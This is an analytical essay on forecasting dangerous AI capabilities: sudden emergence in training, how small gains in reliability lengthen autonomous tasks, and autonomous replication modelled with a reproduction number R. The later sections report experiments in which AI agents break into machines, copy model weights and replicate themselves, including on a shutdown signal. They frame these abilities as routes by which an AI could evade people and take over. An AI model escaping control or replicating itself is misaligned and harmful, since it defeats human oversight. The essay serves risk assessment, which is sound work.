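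Grokking is therefore an example of gradual learning with a sudden result inside a single network, similar to the gradual competence with sudden consequences discussed earlier. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, because the experiments repeat a small set of problems many times, unlike training on a huge body of text. Barez and colleagues say that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings carry over. Internal progress came before the sudden result, which may matter for prediction, although researchers found the signs by working backwards from the finished network.

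### Looking for steps with continuous measures

To rule out jumps created by strict marking, researchers have also looked for steps in continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* tracked a 3.6-million-parameter network as it learned to imitate Shakespeare letter by letter. The paper reports abrupt changes as random fragments gave way to proper words, but these changes didn't show in the loss. This evidence is thin because it comes from one tiny model and some of the measures count whole words, so strict marking may explain part of the change.

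Barez and colleagues describe two more convincing lines of work. In one, researchers tracked the loss on many individual examples and grouped those whose losses changed in similar ways. They found concepts that the model learned abruptly at identifiable moments, although these jumps were not visible in the overall loss curve. In the other, models trained to fill in missing words developed attention patterns that follow the grammar of a sentence during a sharp drop in loss, and improved on a grammar test only afterwards. When researchers suppressed those patterns, the improvement came later, so the connection was probably not a coincidence.

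*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability that Pythia models gave to the correct next token. In one test, the prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, so the correct next token was 9. Its probability stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next. Versions were generally saved 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps.

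Probability is a continuous measure, but plotting it can hide large improvements at low values. If the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, its loss on that token falls by about 9 nats, yet the line on the plot barely leaves zero. Some of the steps that Baherwani and colleagues found could have followed a long period of improvement that their plots didn't show.

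An intervention provides better evidence. The attention patterns of up to 16 heads were copied from the version of the model that could do a task into the previous version, which couldn't. This recovered most of the difference in performance. The rest of the network was evidently almost ready for the task, but the model wasn't yet attending to the right parts of the input.

### The same training with different results

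A random seed, a number chosen at the start of training, determines a network's initial parameters and usually the order in which it sees the data. Researchers who study scaling normally train one model of each size, so they can't distinguish the effect of size from the effect of the seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers hundreds of times.

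In one task, the researchers trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 networks at each model size, differing only in their random seeds. At many sizes, some networks had learned a method that worked on the longer numbers and others had not, with few in between.

The smallest networks all failed. At a certain width or depth, a group of successful networks suddenly appeared, though most still failed. Zhao and colleagues interpret this size as the minimum capacity for the task. As size increased further, the share of networks that succeeded rose gradually, and so did the average score of the successful ones. But the most common score jumped from low to high at the size where successes began to outnumber failures. Anyone who trained one network per size could have seen either a leap or a fairly steady rise, depending on the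 random seeds.

Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure, and still found the two groups, so strict marking doesn't explain the split.

They found a similar split in a real language model. Training large models 80 times would cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5, an open model with half a billion parameters, and reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values. They trained it further on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

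| Share of exam questions in the training data | Results across the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| Above 20% | All around 25% or above |

Guessing scores 25%, so the models near zero weren't giving valid answers. The groups differed mainly in whether a model had relearned the format of the test, which is far from a dangerous ability. Because the runs started from a trained model, they aren't a sample of what full training would produce. Still, they show directly that training loss can hide a split in a single skill. The loss on exam questions fell into separate clusters, but the training loss of the same 80 runs formed a single smooth peak.

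An experiment on grammar shows that two networks can do equally well in familiar cases and behave in opposite ways in new ones. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions. The training questions fitted two rules, one that moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, as English requires, and one that moves the first auxiliary. The second rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Among six-layer networks trained on one particular mixture of sentences, most scored 100% on sentences where the rules differ, and some scored 0%. Both kinds of network were nearly perfect on sentences where the rules agree.

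Baherwani and colleagues show that chance affects whether and when a model acquires an ability. They studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten complete training runs at each size. The ability to repeat a sequence appeared at widely different points in training. It never appeared in some runs of the smaller models, but it appeared in all ten runs at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also acquired it earlier on average. The results were similar for continuing a pattern and for working out which of two people a sentence refers to, although this last ability was still missing from most runs of models with over 100 million parameters.

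Other work has found less variation. In a study by van der Wal and colleagues, cited by Barez and colleagues, abilities generally appeared at similar stages across runs, although a few runs differed substantially. The two findings may be compatible. Baherwani and colleagues mostly tested a single prompt for each ability, and found that different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times. A benchmark with hundreds of questions would average over these differences.

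### What an average over runs leaves out

In an invented example, a successful run scores 90% on a test, an unsuccessful run scores 5%, and the chance of success rises steadily over five model sizes.

| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 50% | 47.5% | 5% or 90% |
| 4 | 70% | 64.5% | 90% |
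| 5 | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

The average rises in a straight line, but no model scores near 47.5%. The line accurately shows how likely a model is to have the ability, but it doesn't match any individual model's score. A developer that trains one model at size 3 will get either almost none of the ability or nearly all of it.

An average can also fall while the models that succeed keep getting better. In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that the mean score fell over a range of network widths and then recovered. The successful networks improved throughout, but fewer networks succeeded in the middle of the range.

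For safety, the first model to have an ability matters more than the average one. If ten developers each train a model of size 1, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them has the ability, even though the average score is only 13.5%. A developer whose model fails the test has therefore learned little about a competitor's model of the same size, or even about its own next run. The 65% figure is only an illustration, because real developers' runs differ in data and methods and may not be independent.

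This randomness seems to shrink as models grow, since all ten of the larger Pythia runs learned to repeat a sequence. A frontier model has probably learned every skill that simple, whatever its random seed. Chance should matter most for skills at the limit of what models of a given size can learn, and a new dangerous ability would at first be one of those skills.

### Many skills or one missing part

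Working through a long task or breaking into a network requires a much broader ability than continuing a list. In Michaud and colleagues' framework, such an ability will improve gradually if it draws on skills learned at widely different points and each skill helps a little, even if each is learned abruptly. The ability will appear suddenly if it depends on one skill, or on several learned close together.

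There is evidence that averaging happens. In the Pythia models, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, and different prompts for one task became solvable at different times. The abilities in van der Wal's study mostly emerged at similar times in every run. If even predicting a single word usually benefits from many skills, a job that involves thousands of decisions probably does too.

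Repeating a sequence requires one attention head that tracks the previous token and another that copies, and Baherwani and colleagues found that neither was enough alone. Their success in transplanting attention patterns shows that a model can have nearly everything it needs for a task and still fail. They found the same in artificial tasks where they knew the correct pattern in advance. In one, each element of a row depended on its close neighbours in the row before. With rows of 512 elements, the networks made no progress in 10,000 steps, but when the researchers nudged attention towards the right places, the networks began to learn within about 100 steps.

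An ability that requires all of its skills can emerge much more suddenly than one that improves with each skill. Suppose an ability involves 20 skills, and a model is equally likely to learn each one at any point over 24 months, independently of the others. After 18 months, the model will have about 15 of them. If each skill contributes a twentieth of the ability, the ability will have improved steadily and be about three-quarters developed. If all 20 are essential, the chance that the model has the ability is 0.3% after 18 months and 18% after 22, then rises to 100% by the end of month 24.

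The evidence for averaging comes mainly from predicting ordinary text, where a partly right guess still lowers the loss. Many takeover-relevant abilities end in success or failure, like the break-in that needs ten correct commands, so they may be closer to the missing-part case. But the evidence for a missing part comes from elementary tasks in models with fewer than a billion parameters, as Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge, and a large model may have several ways to do the same thing. None of these experiments followed a frontier model as it learned to carry out a cyberattack or a week-long project. They show that loss can conceal a sudden jump in a single skill, but not how often a broad ability depends on such a jump.

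A model can also gain a missing part without getting bigger. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, the model almost always failed when exam questions made up 5% of the training data, but always produced valid answers when their share rose above 20%, with no change in model size. The architecture matters too. Baherwani and colleagues found that a network without ordinary attention learned one of their artificial tasks about ten times faster than a transformer, though it did worse on another. A developer who changes the data or the architecture can therefore produce a skill several model sizes earlier than the existing trend would predict.

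## How small gains in reliability can produce long-task autonomy

An AI that needs human help every hour is unlikely to succeed at a takeover. To carry out a plot while people were looking for it, or to keep itself running on stolen computers, it would have to make thousands of decisions without a fatal mistake. Errors compound even over a short sequence, as in the earlier example of a break-in that needs ten correct commands. Over a thousand actions, a difference in accuracy too small for a short test to detect can determine whether a model usually fails or usually finishes.

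### A thousand steps in a row

The formula for strictly marked answers also applies to actions. If one wrong step ruins the task, a model that gets each step right with probability p has a p^n chance of completing n steps. Setting this equal to a required success rate s and taking logarithms gives the longest task it can complete at that rate:

n = ln(s)/ln(p)

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
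|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 37% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

A test of 100 separate steps would barely distinguish the last two models, since one would get a perfect score 90% of the time and the other 99%. Yet only the more reliable model usually completes the long task. Cutting the per-step error rate to a tenth lets a model complete tasks about ten times longer, whatever success rate is required.

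*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. A model that completes one-step tasks half the time must raise its accuracy per step from 50% to 71% to complete two-step tasks as often. To go from 512 steps to 1,024 at the same success rate, it only has to raise its accuracy from 99.86% to 99.93%. On a plot of accuracy, progress would seem to level off even while the length of task the model could complete was growing exponentially.

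### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether models fail at a constant rate. To measure how well models carry out a plan, they supplied the plan and all the necessary knowledge. Each prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

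All the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, except the two smallest, were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models went much longer without a mistake than smaller ones, although their accuracy on the first turn had differed little.

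Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with an error-free record, some models were less accurate than at the start, so the length of the text was part of the problem. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame the effect of length, but errors in the record still made them less accurate. A likely reason is that language models are trained to continue a text plausibly, so they tend to add more mistakes to a record that is full of them.

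Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have this weakness, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training had rewarded correct answers rather than plausible continuations, which may explain the difference. They also started each turn without their earlier reasoning in their context. Removing the earlier turns helped ordinary models too, but asking them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

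In a final test, leading models of 2025 had to add up as many numbers as they could in a single turn. The last column of the table below shows the formula applied to their results.

| Model | Steps completed at 80% success | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |

GPT-5's implied accuracy per step is less than a fifth of a percentage point higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but GPT-5 completed a task 18 times as long. The task is only addition, much of which a model could in theory do in parallel, so the implied accuracies are rough. Sinha and colleagues regard success at such a task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world projects.

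### Noticing and repairing errors

The formula p^n treats every mistake as fatal, but a programmer who notices a bug can fix it. Suppose a model makes an error on a fraction e of its steps and repairs a fraction r of those errors before they do any harm. Its chance of completing n steps becomes

P = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

With an error on 1% of steps and a task of 1,000 steps, the results are as follows.

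| Share of errors repaired | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 95% | 61% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that goes from repairing none of its errors to repairing half of them still almost always fails. If it goes from repairing 90% to repairing 99%, it becomes fairly dependable, though it makes as many errors as before. Error repair could therefore act like the missing part in the previous section, with most of its effect appearing late.

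Outside checks can also let a model complete long tasks. A model with 99% accuracy on each step gets through 100 steps without an error 37% of the time. If an automatic test checks its work after every 100 steps, and the model repeats those steps whenever the test finds an error, each set of 100 takes 2.7 attempts on average. The model will then finish a 1,000-step task with, on average, less than three times the work of doing each step once.

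These calculations assume that the test is sound and that mistakes can be undone. Programming often meets both conditions, but an intruder who sets off an alarm can't undo it. A model could therefore become dependable at programming well before it became dependable at secret operations, even if its error rate were the same in both.

### How METR measures time horizons

Real projects don't divide neatly into equal steps, so METR counts human working time instead. It pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses estimates. AI models then attempt each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails, much as in exact-match scoring. METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to each model's results:

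P = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here σ is the logistic function from the first section, t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at success rate p is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h(1/4)^(1/β).

A two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task the model can do, measured by the time the task would take a person new to the project, such as a freelancer. Someone who already knew the software might need far less time. The model itself usually finishes faster than a person would.

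METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizons were about a fifth as long but followed a similar trend. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025).

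In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin notes METR's admission that very few of its tasks penalize single mistakes. The horizons therefore describe work in which mistakes are easy to fix. Witkin adds that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which he considers more realistic. Those models are now old, but his point about single mistakes applies to any horizon METR measures on such tasks.

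### A half-life for AI agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked whether p^n could explain METR's results. He supposed that a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The model's 50% horizon is then its half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. A model with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

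The horizon at success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first paper, the measured 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted third given the noise.

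Claude Opus 4.5 fits Ord's model much less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. Ord's model would put its 80% horizon at about 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes, only 0.09 times the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5 failed surprisingly often on short tasks, given how well it did on long ones.

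One possible explanation is that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in the study of survival times:

P = exp(−(λt)^k)

When k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as Ord had assumed. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls the longer a model works without failing. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people, and suggests people are better at correcting errors. Larger models had lower failure rates overall, but k did not improve with size.

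This analysis changed Ord's mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) he accepted that the failure rate probably isn't constant. But a k of 0.6 makes the 80% horizon 15% of the 50% horizon, which accounts for only part of the misfit. He had expected Opus 4.5 to have a lower k, closer to the human value, and was puzzled that the estimate was similar to those for other models.

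A k below 1 doesn't prove that models repair their errors. Ord noted in his first paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would also produce a k below 1, even if the failure rate were constant within each task. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that this effect is large. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt were a coin toss, six attempts at a task would all end the same way only 3% of the time. Much of the failure on long tasks therefore comes from tasks that a model can't do, rather than from random slips.

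Measurement problems probably also explain some of the misfit. METR's curve is very sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks, which flatten it and lower the 80% horizon. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Errors in the human timings also tend to lower the 80% horizon.

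The uncertainty is greatest at the high success rates that dependable work requires. For a model with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes, but a k of 0.6 implies about 15 seconds. Ord says that METR's curve generally gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer than the Weibull curve does, and the data don't favour either. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to decide between them. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly for this reason.

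### Where the measurements run out

METR can measure a model precisely only if the model fails at some tasks and succeeds at others. By early 2026 its suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the estimate fell to just over 7 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might change an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

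In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. Lee calculates that a single 160-hour attempt would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take weeks away from their jobs for one.

The limited data also make it hard to extend the trend. A forum post, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four models of progress that matched past data equally well but gave very different forecasts. A sudden acceleration near the top of the range could be a real change or an effect of a few tasks, and nobody would be able to tell which for a while.

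### Week-long tasks and real work

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update based on new evaluations that added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

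The models did worse on tasks whose answers could not be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, even though two of the six had the highest scores on the ECI.

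OpenAI has published success rates for tasks its researchers give to coding agents. The Russian technology site ixbt.com reports them in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in the November report |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If the failure rate were constant, doubling the length of a task would cut success from 46% to about 21%, but the agents still succeeded 35% of the time. The type of work mattered more than the length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved.

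In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses these figures and similar ones from Google to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. After allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he estimates the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons predicted from the models' ECI scores were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend implied.

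Naam's evidence about the level is strong, and the direction of the gap would not much surprise METR, which chooses tidy tasks and times people who are new to them. But at METR's latest rate of growth, a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 18 months of growth. Naam's claim that growth is slower matters more, because slower growth would keep widening the gap.

The horizon's growth rate depends heavily on the required success rate. A curve of METR's type, drawn through OpenAI's two figures for each date, puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in the later data, while the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is crude because it extrapolates from long tasks to much shorter ones. Still, it shows how agents can double their success on tasks of several hours while the length of task that people can safely hand over barely changes. The cognitive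 scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, similarly objects that a chart with a 50% bar doesn't address reliability at all.

### When users began to trust coding agents

Some programmers nevertheless describe a sudden change. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) writes that Opus 4.5 was the first model whose results in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were generally right without correction. Before then, he had to correct the agent too often to use it for daily work. OpenAI's models from the same month had a similar effect on its coding agent.

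On METR's measure, the same model's 80% horizon was about as long as older models'. Willison's account is one experienced user's view in hindsight, and his tasks may have suited the model unusually well. But a gradual improvement can produce a sudden change in how people use a tool.

Consider a hypothetical job that takes a programmer 60 minutes. Explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the agent fails, the programmer spends another 40 minutes cleaning up its work before doing the job by hand. At a 50% success rate, delegating takes 70 minutes on average, which is longer than doing the job by hand. At 70%, it takes 50 minutes, so the programmer starts to delegate every job of this kind. The agent still fails three times in ten, which would be far too often for an AI working where nobody can correct it. A user's report that agents have become dependable is therefore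 good evidence that they are useful, but weaker evidence that they can work alone.

### A narrow or a wide range of skill

If succeeding reliably at long tasks takes only a little more skill than succeeding occasionally, reliability could arrive between one model and the next. The gap is very small when measured by accuracy per step. On a task of 1,000 steps, a model's success rate rises from 10% to 90% as its per-step accuracy rises from 99.77% to 99.99%.

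But if horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the error rate per step falls by a constant proportion in each period. Accuracy therefore rises by less each time, and the last fifth of a percentage point takes a long time to gain. The table, based on a doubling every 3.6 months, shows how much the horizon must grow for the success rate on tasks of a fixed length to rise from 10% to 90%.

| How failure depends on length | Growth in horizon | Doublings | Time |
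|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 22-fold | 4.5 | 16 months |
| Weibull curve with k = 0.6 | 170-fold | 7.4 | 27 months |
| METR's curve with the slope implied by Opus 4.5 | 1,800-fold | 10.8 | 39 months |

At about five ECI points per doubling, even the constant failure rate implies a climb spanning 22 points, twice as many as in the invented example in the first section. For long tasks as a class, the evidence therefore favours a transition that spans a wide range of skill and takes more than a year. Faster progress would shorten the transition, as would a training method that suddenly made models much better at catching their own errors.

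A particular task can still go from impossible to dependable much faster. The curves for a whole class are shallow partly because they combine tasks of very different difficulty. GPT-5 has always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at others, which suggests that the curves for single tasks are steeper. If a model completes 30% of week-long tasks, the average may take another year or more to reach 90%. But the 30% may already include tasks the model completes every time, and a dangerous one could be among them.

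## Autonomous replication and the point at which copies outpace removal

An AI that can finish long tasks by itself could set up copies of itself on computers its developers don't control, which researchers call autonomous replication. This matters for a takeover because people can't stop a scattered population of AIs by switching off one machine. Replication is also the clearest candidate for a threshold that exists in the world rather than in a company's policy. The population dies out if each copy starts, on average, slightly fewer than one other before someone shuts it down, but if the average is slightly more than one, the population can keep growing until it runs short of hardware or defenders change their methods.

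### The arithmetic of R

The reproduction number R, a term from epidemiology, is the average number of new running copies that one copy starts before someone shuts it down. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) counts a new AI system only once it is running and can help create more, so it excludes copies that are only files on a disk.

One copy starts R others on average, those start R² between them, and so on. When R is below 1, the expected total, including the original, is

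1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

When R is 0.9, one copy leads to 10 copies on average, and when R is 0.99, it leads to 100. When R is 1 or more, the average total has no limit.

A population with R above 1 can still die out if its first few copies are unlucky. Suppose that each copy starts new ones at a steady random rate, that defenders remove it at another steady rate, and that R is the first rate divided by the second. The next event in a copy's life is a new copy with probability R/(1 + R) and its own removal with probability 1/(1 + R). Let x be the chance that the line descended from one copy eventually dies out. After a new copy starts, two lines have to die out instead of one, so

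x = 1/(1 + R) + [R/(1 + R)] · x²

The solutions are x = 1 and x = 1/R, and the smaller one is correct. When R is above 1, a line therefore survives with probability 1 − 1/R. The expected number of copies grows at a rate of (R − 1)/L, where L is a copy's average lifetime.

The table assumes a lifetime of 10 days, which is the median time companies take to detect an intruder, according to a security report cited in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

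| R | Expected copies from one original | Chance that the line survives | Time for the expected number to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | Shrinks |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0% | Shrinks |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0% | Shrinks |
| 1.01 | No limit | 1% | 693 days |
| 1.1 | No limit | 9% | 69 days |
| 2 | No limit | 50% | 7 days |

R = 1 is a real threshold, but little changes on the day a population crosses it. At R = 1.1, ten in eleven lineages die out, and the expected number of copies takes nearly four years to grow from one to a million. At R = 2, the same growth takes four and a half months. The danger of a crossing depends on how far R rises above 1 and how quickly copies reproduce.

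The starting number of copies also matters. If 100 copies escape with R = 1.1, their chance of founding a lasting population is above 99.9%. If 10,000 escape with R = 0.9, they will die out, but only after about 100,000 copies have run, which is enough to do considerable harm.

### Testing the parts separately

Nobody has measured R for an AI in the real world, and doing so directly would mean releasing one. Researchers have instead tested the abilities that replication requires. The best-known set of tests is RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025. It has 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights (its trained parameters), getting the model running on new hardware, and keeping it there.

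Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best performer that Air and colleagues mention, passed more than half the time on 15 of the 20 task families, but it had ten tries at each task and needed only one success to pass. A model that succeeds on 7% of single attempts has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so the result is weak evidence that the model is dependable.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracked results on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. They did best on simplified versions of the early stages (obtaining money and computing power) and struggled to set up copies on new machines and keep them running.

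The institute considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. A model with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages would complete all four 13% of the time. The institute also had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly concludes from the RepliBench paper that models could not robustly deploy working copies of themselves.

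### Copying within a machine

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two AI models control of a computer and told each to start a running copy of itself on it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B in 5 of 10. Anyone can download the weights of both models.

The task sometimes took more than 30 steps, and the models could fail in odd ways. Llama sometimes failed to account for a copy needing its own language model, and set up a dummy instead. In another trial, an AI responded to a suspected conflict between programs by shutting down the one running its own model. The team also added code that told an AI to copy itself when it received a shutdown signal, and the AI did so.

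Copying files and starting a program is the easy part of autonomous replication. The AI already had its own weights and a machine with eight powerful processors. It didn't need to earn money, find hardware or get past any defences, and nobody was trying to remove the copies. Ordinary computer worms have long spread under harder conditions without any intelligence. The experiment is good evidence that open models of 2024 could manage one necessary step, but it doesn't support the claim that they had crossed a line beyond which people lose control.

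In a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the group described its work as the first to test the task end to end. Air and colleagues point out that the AI still had direct access to the target machine. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of models released up to mid-2025. They rated the quality of the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative", their lowest grade, because the two studies they assessed had conflicting results. This grade does not mean the ability is unlikely.

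### Breaking in and copying in a single run

In 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested the stages of replication together. Their agents had to break into a second computer, install a language model there and get it to answer requests. The open models copied themselves. Claude and GPT models can't copy themselves because their weights stay on their developers' servers, so they installed the open model Qwen3.5-122B instead.

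The results for three successive Claude models show where the difficulty lay.

| Model | Release | Gained control of the target | Copied the weights | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% | 97% | 81% |

Success rose from 16% to 81% in three months, while METR's estimates of the two models' time horizons rose by a factor of about two and a half. Most of the gain came from the last step, getting the copied model to work. This pattern is expected when a plan succeeds only if every step does. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded in a combined 132 compliant runs, but GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of its runs.

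The experiment also qualifies the objection to Pan and colleagues' work. Most of the failures here occurred during copying, but only because the break-in was so easy. The target had a single simple weakness and no defensive layers, and the prompt told the model which machine to attack. Each Claude figure comes from fewer than 40 runs against that one target. The jump between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is too large to be chance, but with a harder target it would probably have come at a later model.

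Smaller open models are not far behind. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-centre processor, succeeded in 33% of the runs where it didn't refuse. In a separate demonstration, it spread across three target machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes from a single prompt. Each copy attacked the next machine without human help, though the researchers had supplied the machines and their weaknesses.

A chain of copies depends more on the copies' ability than on the original's. Opus 4.6 left behind Qwen3.5-122B, which itself succeeded in only 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. A very capable model could therefore start a line of AIs whose R is well below 1.

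Refusals also lower R, since a copy that refuses to attack creates no new copies. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of its runs against the first target, and counting those runs as failures cuts its success rate from 19% to 7%. But this protection is weak, because anyone with an open model's weights can train it to stop refusing.

While these scores were rising, AI companies reduced the role of replication in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy originally made replication a trigger for stronger safeguards. The 2024 version demoted it to a checkpoint, and Air and colleagues report that the 2026 version removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that no longer affects releases. Companies may therefore not announce that a model has crossed a replication threshold, regardless of how R changes.

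### Why a high score doesn't give R

Crawley and Tanaka's model shows what the scores leave out. In each short interval, every AI in a population has a chance q of succeeding in an attempt to add others. A success adds κ new ones on average, and over the same interval a fraction μ of the population disappears. An AI lasts 1/μ intervals on average, so

R = κq/μ

Replication tests provide some evidence about q, but almost none about μ, which depends on the defenders, and little about how often an AI would get the chance to try.

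If each copy of Qwen3.6-27B lasts 10 days, finds one suitable machine a day and succeeds 33% of the time, then R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, is 3.3. If it finds only one machine a month, R is 0.11, and even a perfect success rate would raise it only to 0.33. A suitable machine needs a powerful processor, must be reachable from the internet and must have a weakness that the AI can exploit. Air and colleagues consider finding such machines the likely main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they didn't test it.

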